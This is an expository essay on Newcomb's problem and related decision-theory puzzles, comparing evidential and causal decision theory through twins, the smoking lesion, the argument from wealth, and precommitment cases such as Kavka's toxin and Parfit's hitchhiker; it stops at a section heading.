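# Choosing for all one's copies: whether a decision procedure settles past predictions and the situations one meets

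## Newcomb's problem, the two standard theories and three versions of the claim

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. It usually assumes that a choice can affect only what comes after it. But some decision theorists think that an agent who settles on a way of deciding also settles what all its copies do and the content of every accurate prediction about it, even if the copies ran and the predictions were made before the choice. If they are right, an agent has some say over which situations it meets, even when someone else set them up long ago.

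The debate goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The arithmetic is simple, but the two standard theories of rational choice give opposite answers.

### The two boxes

A chooser stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined her and predicted her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all of this, and that the predictor is usually right, but she does not know what it predicted.

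| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states two conditions that Newcomb's problem must meet. First, the predictor must fill the boxes before the chooser starts deliberating, since otherwise her thinking might causally influence the forecast. Second, nothing she knows about herself may give her reason to doubt that the predictor's general accuracy holds in her own case, whichever act she picks. Neal discusses a published vignette that breaks the second condition. A predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence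 about the contents, so the case no longer poses Newcomb's problem.

There is less agreement about how accurate the predictor has to be. Nozick wanted near-certainty, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%. Neal disagrees, and thinks many people would still take only one. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow sets up the puzzle with an accuracy of 60%. A figure of 90% is common in the literature and makes the arithmetic easy.

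### Two formulas

Both standard theories score an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. They differ over which probability to use. A stands for an act, S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world (here, box full and box empty), and v for the value of an outcome.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state *given that* the chooser performs the act:

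V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × v(Sᵢ and A)

Causal decision theory (CDT) restricts itself to states that the act cannot causally affect, and uses their plain probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × v(Sᵢ and A)

V measures how good the news would be if the chooser learned that she was going to do A. U measures how much good doing A would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the main formulations of CDT. The earliest replaces P(Sᵢ | A) with the probability of a conditional, "if she were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". Because her act does not cause the forecast, that probability equals P(Sᵢ). All the formulations lead to the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

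Now take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Under EDT the sums are:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, and it is not close.

Under CDT, the predictor's 90% accuracy hardly matters. It affects only p, the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both should put p at 0.5, and compares $500,000 for one-boxing with $501,000 for two-boxing. A chooser who is practically sure that she will take both should put p at about 0.1, and compares about $100,000 with $101,000.

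A convinced two-boxer who follows CDT expects to leave with $101,000, the same figure that EDT gives for two-boxing. The theories differ over what one-boxing would mean for her. On CDT, she would face the same boxes and leave with $1,000 less, whereas on EDT she would very probably have a full box in front of her.

The disagreement does not need an impressive predictor. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher EDT value when

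R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Anything a shade better than a coin toss will do. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two sums. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, it would rise to 0.55. It also assumes that twice the money is worth twice as much to the chooser.

Many readers of *Scientific American* found this calculation decisive. Nozick read the magazine's letters on the problem and reported on them in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the 0.5005 cutoff and thought no paradox remained.

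### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. If it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so it is the better choice. An act "dominates" another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some.

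The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend to the story. She helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the chooser better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The chooser therefore knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise without looking at the signal, and would know it even if there were no friend.

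One-boxers can point out that dominance reasoning fails when the states depend on the acts. A student might argue that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she has more fun if she has not studied, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely, and the two-boxer may be making the same mistake about the million. Nozick also showed that the dominance disappears if the table's states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then yields $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0, so neither choice is better in both states.

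Nozick thought this reply failed because of an invented case about inheritance. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom carried a gene that kills its carriers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he picks baseball to be safe. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice changes the man's estimate of who his father was but not who his father was. So a merely probabilistic link between act and state should not be enough to make dominance reasoning inapplicable; the act has to influence the state. But Nozick cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one unless somebody can also explain why the hard one looks hard.

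The two theories differ in the kind of independence they require for a dominance argument. EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. Theorists who say that a choice extends to the chooser's copies and to predictions of it question whether the contents of the box are independent, in every sense that matters, of what the chooser settles.

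### Procedures, instances, copies and policies

A *decision procedure* is the rule or computation that takes an agent's situation as input and gives an act as output. An *instance* is one physical run of a procedure. If two calculators in different cities both add 6288 and 1048, they run two instances of the same computation, and both show 7336. A *copy* of an agent is another system that runs the same procedure on the same input.

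A *predictor* is a person or thing that forecasts the choice and arranges the situation based on that forecast. It may or may not contain an instance of the chooser's procedure. One predictor might simulate the chooser in full, a possibility that later writers emphasized. Another might have only a good description of how she reasons. A third might use her age and education and still be right more often than not.

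A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. In the standard problem the agent sees nothing that indicates what is in the opaque box, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. If the box were glass, the two choices would differ, because a policy could be to take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none.

### Three things the claim might mean

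"My choice settles what the predictor did" can mean at least three things.

1. *Backward causation*: the act, performed now, changes what happened earlier.
2. *Logical dependence*: the output of the procedure fixes what all its instances do, past ones included, as a matter of logic.
3. *Ordinary causation*: having the procedure before the forecast causes the forecast in the usual way, and so causes the agent to meet a full box or an empty one.

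Backward causation requires the choice to influence the predictor's earlier decision about how to fill the box. Most writers exclude this by stipulation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the problem as a causal diagram with no arrow from act to forecast, because the forecast comes first. But Gallow describes an essay by Huw Price and Yang Liu, who hold that facts about causation rest on facts about which acts are rational means to which ends. If one-boxing is a good way to get the million, then on their account it causes the earlier forecast, and CDT and EDT no longer disagree.

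Newcomb devised a test for believers in backward causation. Suppose the predictor writes down a whole number, which is prime exactly when it forecasts one-boxing, and the chooser gets the million only if the number is prime. The case challenges these believers because no choice can make a number prime. Nozick replied on their behalf that the choice would only have to affect which number the predictor wrote down, which is an event rather than a fact of arithmetic.

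Logical dependence does involve a mathematical fact of that kind, namely what a certain function returns for a certain input. No signal travels into the past. The chooser's act and the predictor's forecast agree for the same reason that the two calculators agree, and on this view they would agree however far apart they were, even with no shared history. The claim holds only if the chooser's deliberation runs some definite function and the forecast comes from that function or from an accurate model of it. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not remove it. It must also make sense to ask what would have happened if the function had returned something else. This requirement is awkward because a function that returns "both boxes" for an input does so necessarily, so the question has an impossible if-clause. Philosophers call this a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build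 a theory on this version of the claim in *Functional Decision Theory*, and they name the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about counterpossibles as its main drawback relative to CDT.

A chooser's procedure can influence the forecast through ordinary causation. She already had the procedure when the predictor examined her, it left traces in whatever the predictor measured, and those traces shaped the forecast. She must also still have it when she reaches the boxes, or the forecast will be wrong. Sjölander works out how strong this influence has to be to matter, using a case in which someone sets the decision theory of a whole population, say through schooling. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when everybody follows CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each person the small sum and costs them, on average, Δ times the large one. The CDT population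 therefore does better only if Δ is below the ratio of the small sum to the large, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

High accuracy does not guarantee that Δ is above this threshold. A predictor that relies on age, sex and education may be right about most people as they are, because those factors influence how people decide. If the same people learned a different decision theory, the predictor's forecasts would not change, so Δ would be zero and learning the theory would not have gotten anyone a full box.

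### Evidence that changes hands

Writers on Newcomb's problem often support one of these versions with evidence for another. Most often they cite the predictor's track record, which shows that forecasts and acts agree, but all three versions would lead one to expect that. To tell them apart, one would have to intervene on the act or the procedure. If someone grabbed the chooser's hand at the last second and made her take both boxes, leaving her procedure untouched, this could affect what the predictor had put in the box only through backward causation. If she instead adopted a new procedure after the forecast, ordinary causation would leave the contents as the old procedure had made them.

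Arguments about commitment similarly move from a premise about what a person can cause before the forecast to a conclusion about what she should do after it. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* treats it as uncontroversial that someone who knows the forecast is coming, and can bind herself to one-boxing before it is made, should do so. CDT agrees, because binding herself can causally affect the forecast. But Schwarz's students gave this as their reason for one-boxing in general, and many of them accepted, after some discussion, that it would also support one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT favours taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares make the step explicit, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes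 a way to accept the premise and resist the conclusion, which is to hold that cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational even though one-boxing is not.

Some of Gardner's correspondents would try to settle on one box if the predictor had not yet made its forecast when they began to think, and would take both if it had. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the decision predates the forecast even for someone who had never heard of the problem, because later reflection only reveals a view that was latent all along. Ordinary causation would then apply even when someone begins deliberating after the forecast. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion.

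## From 1969: identical reasoners, common causes and the argument from wealth

Nozick's 1969 essay already described two people who make matching choices because they are alike. Nozick explicitly declined, as Neal points out, to consider influence backwards in time, which would be the simplest way for one choice to settle the other. But he conceded in an endnote that in some cases such influence might be the only basis for rejecting the dominance argument, and that someone who grants that no such influence exists may still feel that they are influencing the past.

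The exclusion matters because the prizes are so unequal. Suppose a follower of CDT gives probability q to the hypothesis that her choice causes the earlier prediction. One-boxing then gains her q × $1,000,000 in expectation and costs her the $1,000, so she should take one box if q is above one in a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) accept this in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, and would take one box unless they knew that the choice had no causal bearing on the contents.

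### Twins who reason alike

Nozick's twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Nozick's version, the twins share their genes, and one gene inclines its carriers to defect. If one twin defects, this is evidence that both have the gene, so his brother will probably defect too, even though neither twin influences the other.

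Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the game has the payoffs of a Newcomb problem made symmetrical, with each player in the position of both chooser and predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. Lewis offers each player $1,000, to take or leave. Each also receives $1,000,000 if, and only if, the *other* player leaves the thousand. One player's winnings are:

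| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 (cooperate) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 (defect) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with the other player in place of the predictor. Lewis gets from Newcomb's problem to this one by removing inessential features. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose result would be good evidence of what the chooser does. One such process would be a replica of the chooser making a replica of the choice. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, but the easiest to find is another person in the same predicament.

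The likeness can be slight. Let *a* be the player's probability that the other leaves the thousand if she leaves hers, and *b* her probability that the other takes it if she takes hers. Under EDT, leaving the thousand is worth a × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is better when

(a + b) / 2 > 0.5005

The cutoff is the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the accuracy is now an average over the two acts. EDT can favour cooperating even if she expects the other player to defect. If she puts the chance that the other player cooperates at 6% given that she cooperates and 5% given that she defects, the average accuracy is 50.5% (the mean of 6% and 95%), and EDT favours cooperating by $60,000 to $51,000.

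Lewis would still take the thousand, no matter how alike the two players were or how sure he was that they would decide alike. The other player's choice does not depend on his, so taking the thousand leaves him $1,000 better off whatever the other player does. In his view, people who cooperate with a twin hold the same opinion as one-boxers, and people who defect hold the same opinion as two-boxers.

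José Luis Bermúdez, among others, resisted the identification. He objected that the beliefs needed for a Newcomb problem conflict with those needed for a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who is certain that her twin will match her regards only two of the four outcomes as possible, so it is doubtful that she still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. This objection has some force against perfect twins, but Lewis's cutoff weakens it, since a likeness barely better than chance leaves all four outcomes open.

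### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that sufficiently rational players would cooperate, and in 1983 he tested the idea on twenty friends. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the column that reported the results. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and the choice counted in a separate game against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

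Hofstadter reasoned that if logic alone determines the right choice, it determines the same choice for everyone in the same position. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so they should cooperate.

Hofstadter held that this applies even if the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her belief about what the other children wrote, without imagining that the figures in their envelopes have changed. Similarly, a player who is first inclined to defect and then sees a compelling reason to cooperate should conclude that the others saw it too. Hofstadter explicitly denied that this involved telepathy or any effect on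 the past.

The argument assumes that the other players are rational, count on everyone else to be rational, count on everyone to count on this, and so on without end. Hofstadter called such players *superrational*. EDT requires much less. As Lewis observed, two players may be alike because they are irrational in the same way, and their choices are then just as good evidence of each other.

Even superrational players cannot work out which answer is right just from knowing that they will all reach the same one. The schoolchildren do not write down whichever number it would be best for everyone to write down. If the dominance argument is sound, superrational players will all see this and defect. Hofstadter admitted that a player convinced of D should expect D from the others, and that "choice" was a misleading word here. The argument for cooperation needs a further premise, that a player should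 judge an answer by what would happen if everyone reasoning alike gave it. The theorists of logical dependence later defended a premise of this kind.

Players who reason identically can still act differently if the rule they share involves chance. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly one does, that person wins a billion dollars. Nobody wins if all of them send one or if none do. The best common rule is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

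The friends disappointed Hofstadter. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Those who cooperated mostly did so for reasons other than Hofstadter's: one tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the others would, and then defected because defection pays more against any such mixture. He had used his own inclination to predict the others' choices, but he did not treat his final decision as evidence about them.

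EDT may not have told these friends to cooperate. With Hofstadter's payoffs, and if two players are equally likely to match whichever act one of them chooses, it favours cooperation only when the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty friends, 106 (56%) matched. A player who expected no higher chance of matching than that should have defected on either theory. The case for cooperating is much stronger between close copies, and strongest between identical deterministic programs, which cannot give different answers to the same input.

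### The smoking lesion

Two acts can also be correlated because of a shared cause that has nothing to do with reasoning. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged doctors to take seriously the hypothesis that one gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers kept Fisher's hypothesis as a test case, usually called "the smoking lesion". In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory that became EDT, considers smokers who may continue or quit and supposes that 30% of them carry the bad form of the gene.

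| | Bad form (30%) | Good form (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing to smoke | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of cancer if the smoker continues | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of cancer if the smoker quits | 20% | 1% |

Over the whole population, 9.3% of those who continue smoking get cancer, against 2.5% of those who quit. But quitting protects nobody, and among smokers with the same form of the gene, those who quit get cancer at the same rate as those who continue.

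Suppose that smoking is worth 5 units to her and cancer is worth −100. If she uses the population figures in the EDT formula, continuing has an expected value of 5 − 9.3 = −4.3 and quitting has one of −2.5, so according to EDT she should quit. This looks like a mistake, the same one made by Nozick's would-be academic who took up baseball to avoid having a fatal gene. CDT gives the answer that almost everyone accepts, which is that she should keep smoking. Whether or not she has the bad form, she is 5 units better off if she smokes.

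Defenders of EDT reply with the *tickle defence*, which holds that the theory, properly applied, gives this answer too. A gene that makes people smoke presumably works by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and the smoker can notice whether she has it. Suppose that all carriers of the bad form feel the craving and nobody else does. The smoker should then put her chance of cancer at 20% if she feels the craving and 1% if she doesn't, whether she continues or quits. Noticing whether she has the craving already gives her all the evidence that her choice could provide, so under EDT she should smoke.

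Nozick had seen the difficulty in 1969. In another endnote, he granted that the man's *preference* for the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing that life. He thought that repairing the example would require a tendency that shows only in the decision and not in the preferences behind it, and he was unsure that anyone could describe such a tendency coherently.

The defence fails if the smoker cannot detect what the gene does to her. It might alter how she weighs reasons without giving her any craving. Jeffrey questioned whether she would then have a decision to make. If her genes fix the odds that she will continue smoking, whether at nine to one or at evens, she is closer to discovering a decision already made than to making one. Jeffrey concluded that Newcomb problems are not genuine decision problems. That seems hard to accept, since taking one box or two is about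 as easy as an act can be, and Jeffrey acknowledged that this ease is what makes Newcomb's own case so strange.

The tickle defence would turn followers of EDT into two-boxers if the predictor simply detected an inclination that the chooser could notice in herself, because her final choice would then tell her nothing more about the box. But Newcomb's problem excludes this case by stipulation. Neal's condition on what the chooser may know about herself explicitly covers any initial inclination she feels.

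*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem and the causal structure of the smoking lesion. The predictor reads the chooser's DNA instead of simulating her. Most two-boxers have a certain gene and one-boxers lack it, and the predictor fills the opaque box only for people without the gene. Someone who would smoke in the smoking lesion but take one box in Newcomb's problem has to explain how the two differ. A follower of EDT can reply that it matters whether the chooser has other evidence about her genes. Someone who believes in logical dependence can reply that a simulation of the chooser is an instance of her decision procedure, while a gene is not.

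Jeffrey used similar reasoning against Hofstadter. Before a schoolgirl has done her division, learning that she will write 39 would be evidence that a boy doing the same division will write 39. Once she has worked out the answer, she knows what he will write, and if she then wrote 49 out of mischief, that would be no reason to think he had too. The argument for cooperation requires the probability that the other player matches her to stay constant while she deliberates, and it does not. Jeffrey did not infer that she should defect. He thought she does not yet know what is moving her, which is a different problem from being undecided between two acts. The objection is strongest against players who share only a trait or training, because a copy that runs her whole procedure, including the mischief, would also write 49.

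### The argument from wealth

One-boxers also have a blunter argument, which is that they end up richer. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. The argument gets its usual name from Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), whose title comes from the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, relies on it heavily. Schwarz writes, in a piece also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed's book discusses at any length.

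Two-boxers do not dispute the figures. An economist who wrote to Gardner's column in the 1970s had already objected that one-boxers were comparing the average winnings of two groups, when the question was what one person could get by choosing differently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the best-known reply in 1978, writing that if a good predictor sets out to reward irrational choices, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before anyone chooses. Two-boxers never had a million to turn down. *Poor one-boxers*, a post on Schwarz's blog, makes the same point with an example in which one-boxers mostly get to choose between $100 and $110, and two-boxers between nothing and $10.

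Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. If a predictor could arrange to enrich the irrational on *any* theory of rationality, nobody could use wealth as evidence. So he imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave a million only if it predicts that the chooser will make the choice that is irrational by EDT. He found that no such predictor is possible. By EDT, a chooser should take one box if doing so raises her probability of the million by more than 0.001 compared with taking both. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, so choosing it makes the million almost certain, and one-boxing is rational after all. If two-boxing is irrational, it turns out to be rational for the same reason. If the two are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. One-boxing then loses by $1,000, which breaks the tie.

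A follower of EDT therefore cannot face an announced reward for disobeying the theory, while a follower of CDT can. Lewis called the matter a standoff, in which each side could consistently keep its view of what the money showed, and he did not think it refuted CDT. Followers of EDT do not always end up richer, either. If both boxes are transparent, they take both, so an accurate predictor will leave most of them without the million.

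Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, proposes that the mark of rationality is the wealth people *create* in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. By this measure, two-boxers do better, because every time they play they take $1,000 that one-boxers leave behind. The measure is sensible if the chooser does not determine what is in the opaque box. One-boxers who think their choice settles the contents will say that the measure leaves out a million dollars they created.

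Adam Bales tried to find a test of fairness that both sides could accept. He imagines people who each press a button marked with a hair colour. Black-haired people get $1,000,000 for pressing "black", blonde people get $100 for pressing "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If 99% of each group press the right button, those who press "black" average about $990,000 and those who press "blonde" about $99. The blonde people get less even though they chose well. The comparison is unfair because the two groups had different opportunities through no choice of their own.

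So Bales requires that the people compared be in the same circumstances, apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions *make a difference to*. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is fair if that phrase is read evidentially, but unfair if it is read causally, because their boxes held different sums before they chose. The argument from wealth therefore works only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, and whether to reject it is the point in dispute.

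Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden thought they had found a case that avoids the deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which it expects the agent to take. People who take A leave with $1,000,000, and people who take C leave with nothing. But B pays more than A if the predictor expected A, and the same otherwise, so an agent who follows CDT rules out A. She then concludes that the predictor did not expect A. C is then at least as good as B, and better if the predictor expected B, so she takes C and gets no money. Hare and Hedden conclude that CDT is mistaken, since here causal reasoning does not even show that she got more than she would have by choosing A. Bales replies that anyone who takes C faced three empty crates and could not have caused them to be otherwise. She did as well as she could have, and calling her choice irrational again presupposes that the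 causal reading is wrong.

Caspar Oesterheld concludes more generally that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a theory. Theorists were still proposing measures of performance in 2026. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory objected to Oesterheld that the twin Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious metric, namely how much the players get. With Lewis's payoffs, twins who cooperate get $1,000,000 each and twins who defect get $1,000 each. But this comparison changes both players' choices. If only one player's choice changes, she always gets $1,000 more by defecting. Which comparison is fair depends on whether a player's choice makes a difference to what her twin does.

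## From 1983: choosing a disposition before the prediction is made

A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. Two-boxers accept that a disposition to one-box can cause a predictor to fill the opaque box, but they deny that this gives anyone a reason to leave the $1,000 behind once the money is in place. From the 1980s on, several philosophers tried to show that it does give such a reason.

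### A toxin and a ride out of the desert

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about a reward for intending to do something. Somers (2010), in *Kavka’s toxin puzzle*, reproduces the original wording. A billionaire offers someone a toxin that will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 in the morning if, at midnight, she intends to drink the toxin the following afternoon. She does not have to drink it to get the money, which will reach her account hours before the time for drinking it.

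If the billionaire were paying her to drink, she would drink, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon, drinking can bring her only the illness. She can foresee this at midnight, and it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she expects to have no reason to do. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hiring someone to punish her if she backs out. He concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention has to rest on reasons for the act, not on the benefits of having the intention. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but judged the recommended act irrational, so a rational player could not follow the recommendation.

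In the hitchhiker case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a person makes the prediction instead of the billionaire's brain scanner. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and a passing stranger could drive him home. He has no money with him, so he promises a reward on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he expects to be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. The stranger can tell and leaves him there. Later writers often replace the stranger with a near-perfect predictor and the reward with $1,000 from a cash machine in town.

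Under both CDT and EDT, the man should keep his money when he gets to the cash machine. He is already safe, so paying cannot cause his rescue, and it would give him no good news that he doesn't already have. But a man who follows either theory will probably never reach the town. Theorists of updateless choice, who assess a whole policy from a standpoint before the agent's observations, later treated such cases as important.

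But before the stranger decides, CDT favours becoming someone who pays. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the man and the stranger reads him correctly 90% of the time. A disposition to pay is worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and a disposition to refuse is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. If the man knew how to acquire the disposition to pay, he would accept considerable expense or discomfort to do so.

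### Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), worked out when such a disposition benefits the person who has it, among people who meet in pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act best for her on each occasion, so she defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone she takes to be another constrained maximiser, even though defecting would get her more, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

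Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and loses out. The average payoffs are:

- Constrained maximiser: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
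- Straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint therefore does better when p/q > (1 + r)/r. Successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. A follower of CDT can accept this calculation, because a person's disposition causally affects how others treat her.

Gauthier then went beyond CDT by holding that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On this view, the man at the cash machine acts rationally when he pays, because a disposition to pay was the best one for him to have.

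Edward McClennen reached a similar view by thinking about planning in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want at each later stage, discards every plan he would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. In the desert, he sees that he would not pay, so he discards the plan "promise and then pay". A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it through because he adopted it, even if another act would look better to someone who arrived at the last stage with no plan.

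Resoluteness need not involve any loss of control. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a person who acts on a past decision still controls what she does at the time. The decision has rational authority over her, rather than triggering a mechanism that forces her to act. Bermúdez (2010) sees a difficulty for McClennen, however. Resolute choice seems compelling from a perspective that takes in the whole plan, but nobody can guide her action from that perspective. At midnight, the drinker in Kavka's puzzle can see that it is a good plan to get ill and end up with a million, but in the afternoon she is choosing only whether to drink.

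Justin Fisher's *disposition-based decision theory* revises Gauthier's. It compares dispositions by their expected causal effects as of some time before the act, and treats an act as rational if the best disposition would produce it. Which disposition is best can depend on that time, because a disposition to one-box has good effects if the time falls before the predictor's examination but only costs money if it falls afterwards.

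### Binding oneself, and acting as though one had

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of being able to bind oneself. An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that some course of action would have led to. Or she might have extra willpower, so that she always does what she planned. Only the extra options help a follower of CDT or EDT, because an agent who plans to act against her theory and then does so was not a follower of it.

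An agent can need to bind herself even when there is no predictor. In a case that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, CDT would permit that, and she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

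Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's inability to bind herself is at fault, not the decision theory. Meacham points out that this excuse would change the argument from wealth, because it helps EDT more than CDT. Arntzenius had earlier described a series of bets on which followers of EDT lose money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She expects to be down $7 after ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to be up $7.

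A follower of EDT who could bind herself before hearing the predictor would bet on the Yankees too and avoid her losses. Binding does not always help a follower of CDT. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, no commitment she makes can causally affect it, so she takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

Meacham rejects the excuse, comparing it to an earlier and equally doubtful habit of defending decision theories by supposing that agents can always randomise. On Meacham's own *cohesive* decision theory, agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act at the outset. The agent considers policies covering every decision she could face, finds the one with the highest expected value by her initial degrees of belief, and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. She needs no special power to bind herself. The theory has a causal and an evidential version,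 and on the causal version the agent's policy presumably still cannot affect a forecast that predates everything about her.

### Spohn's diagrams

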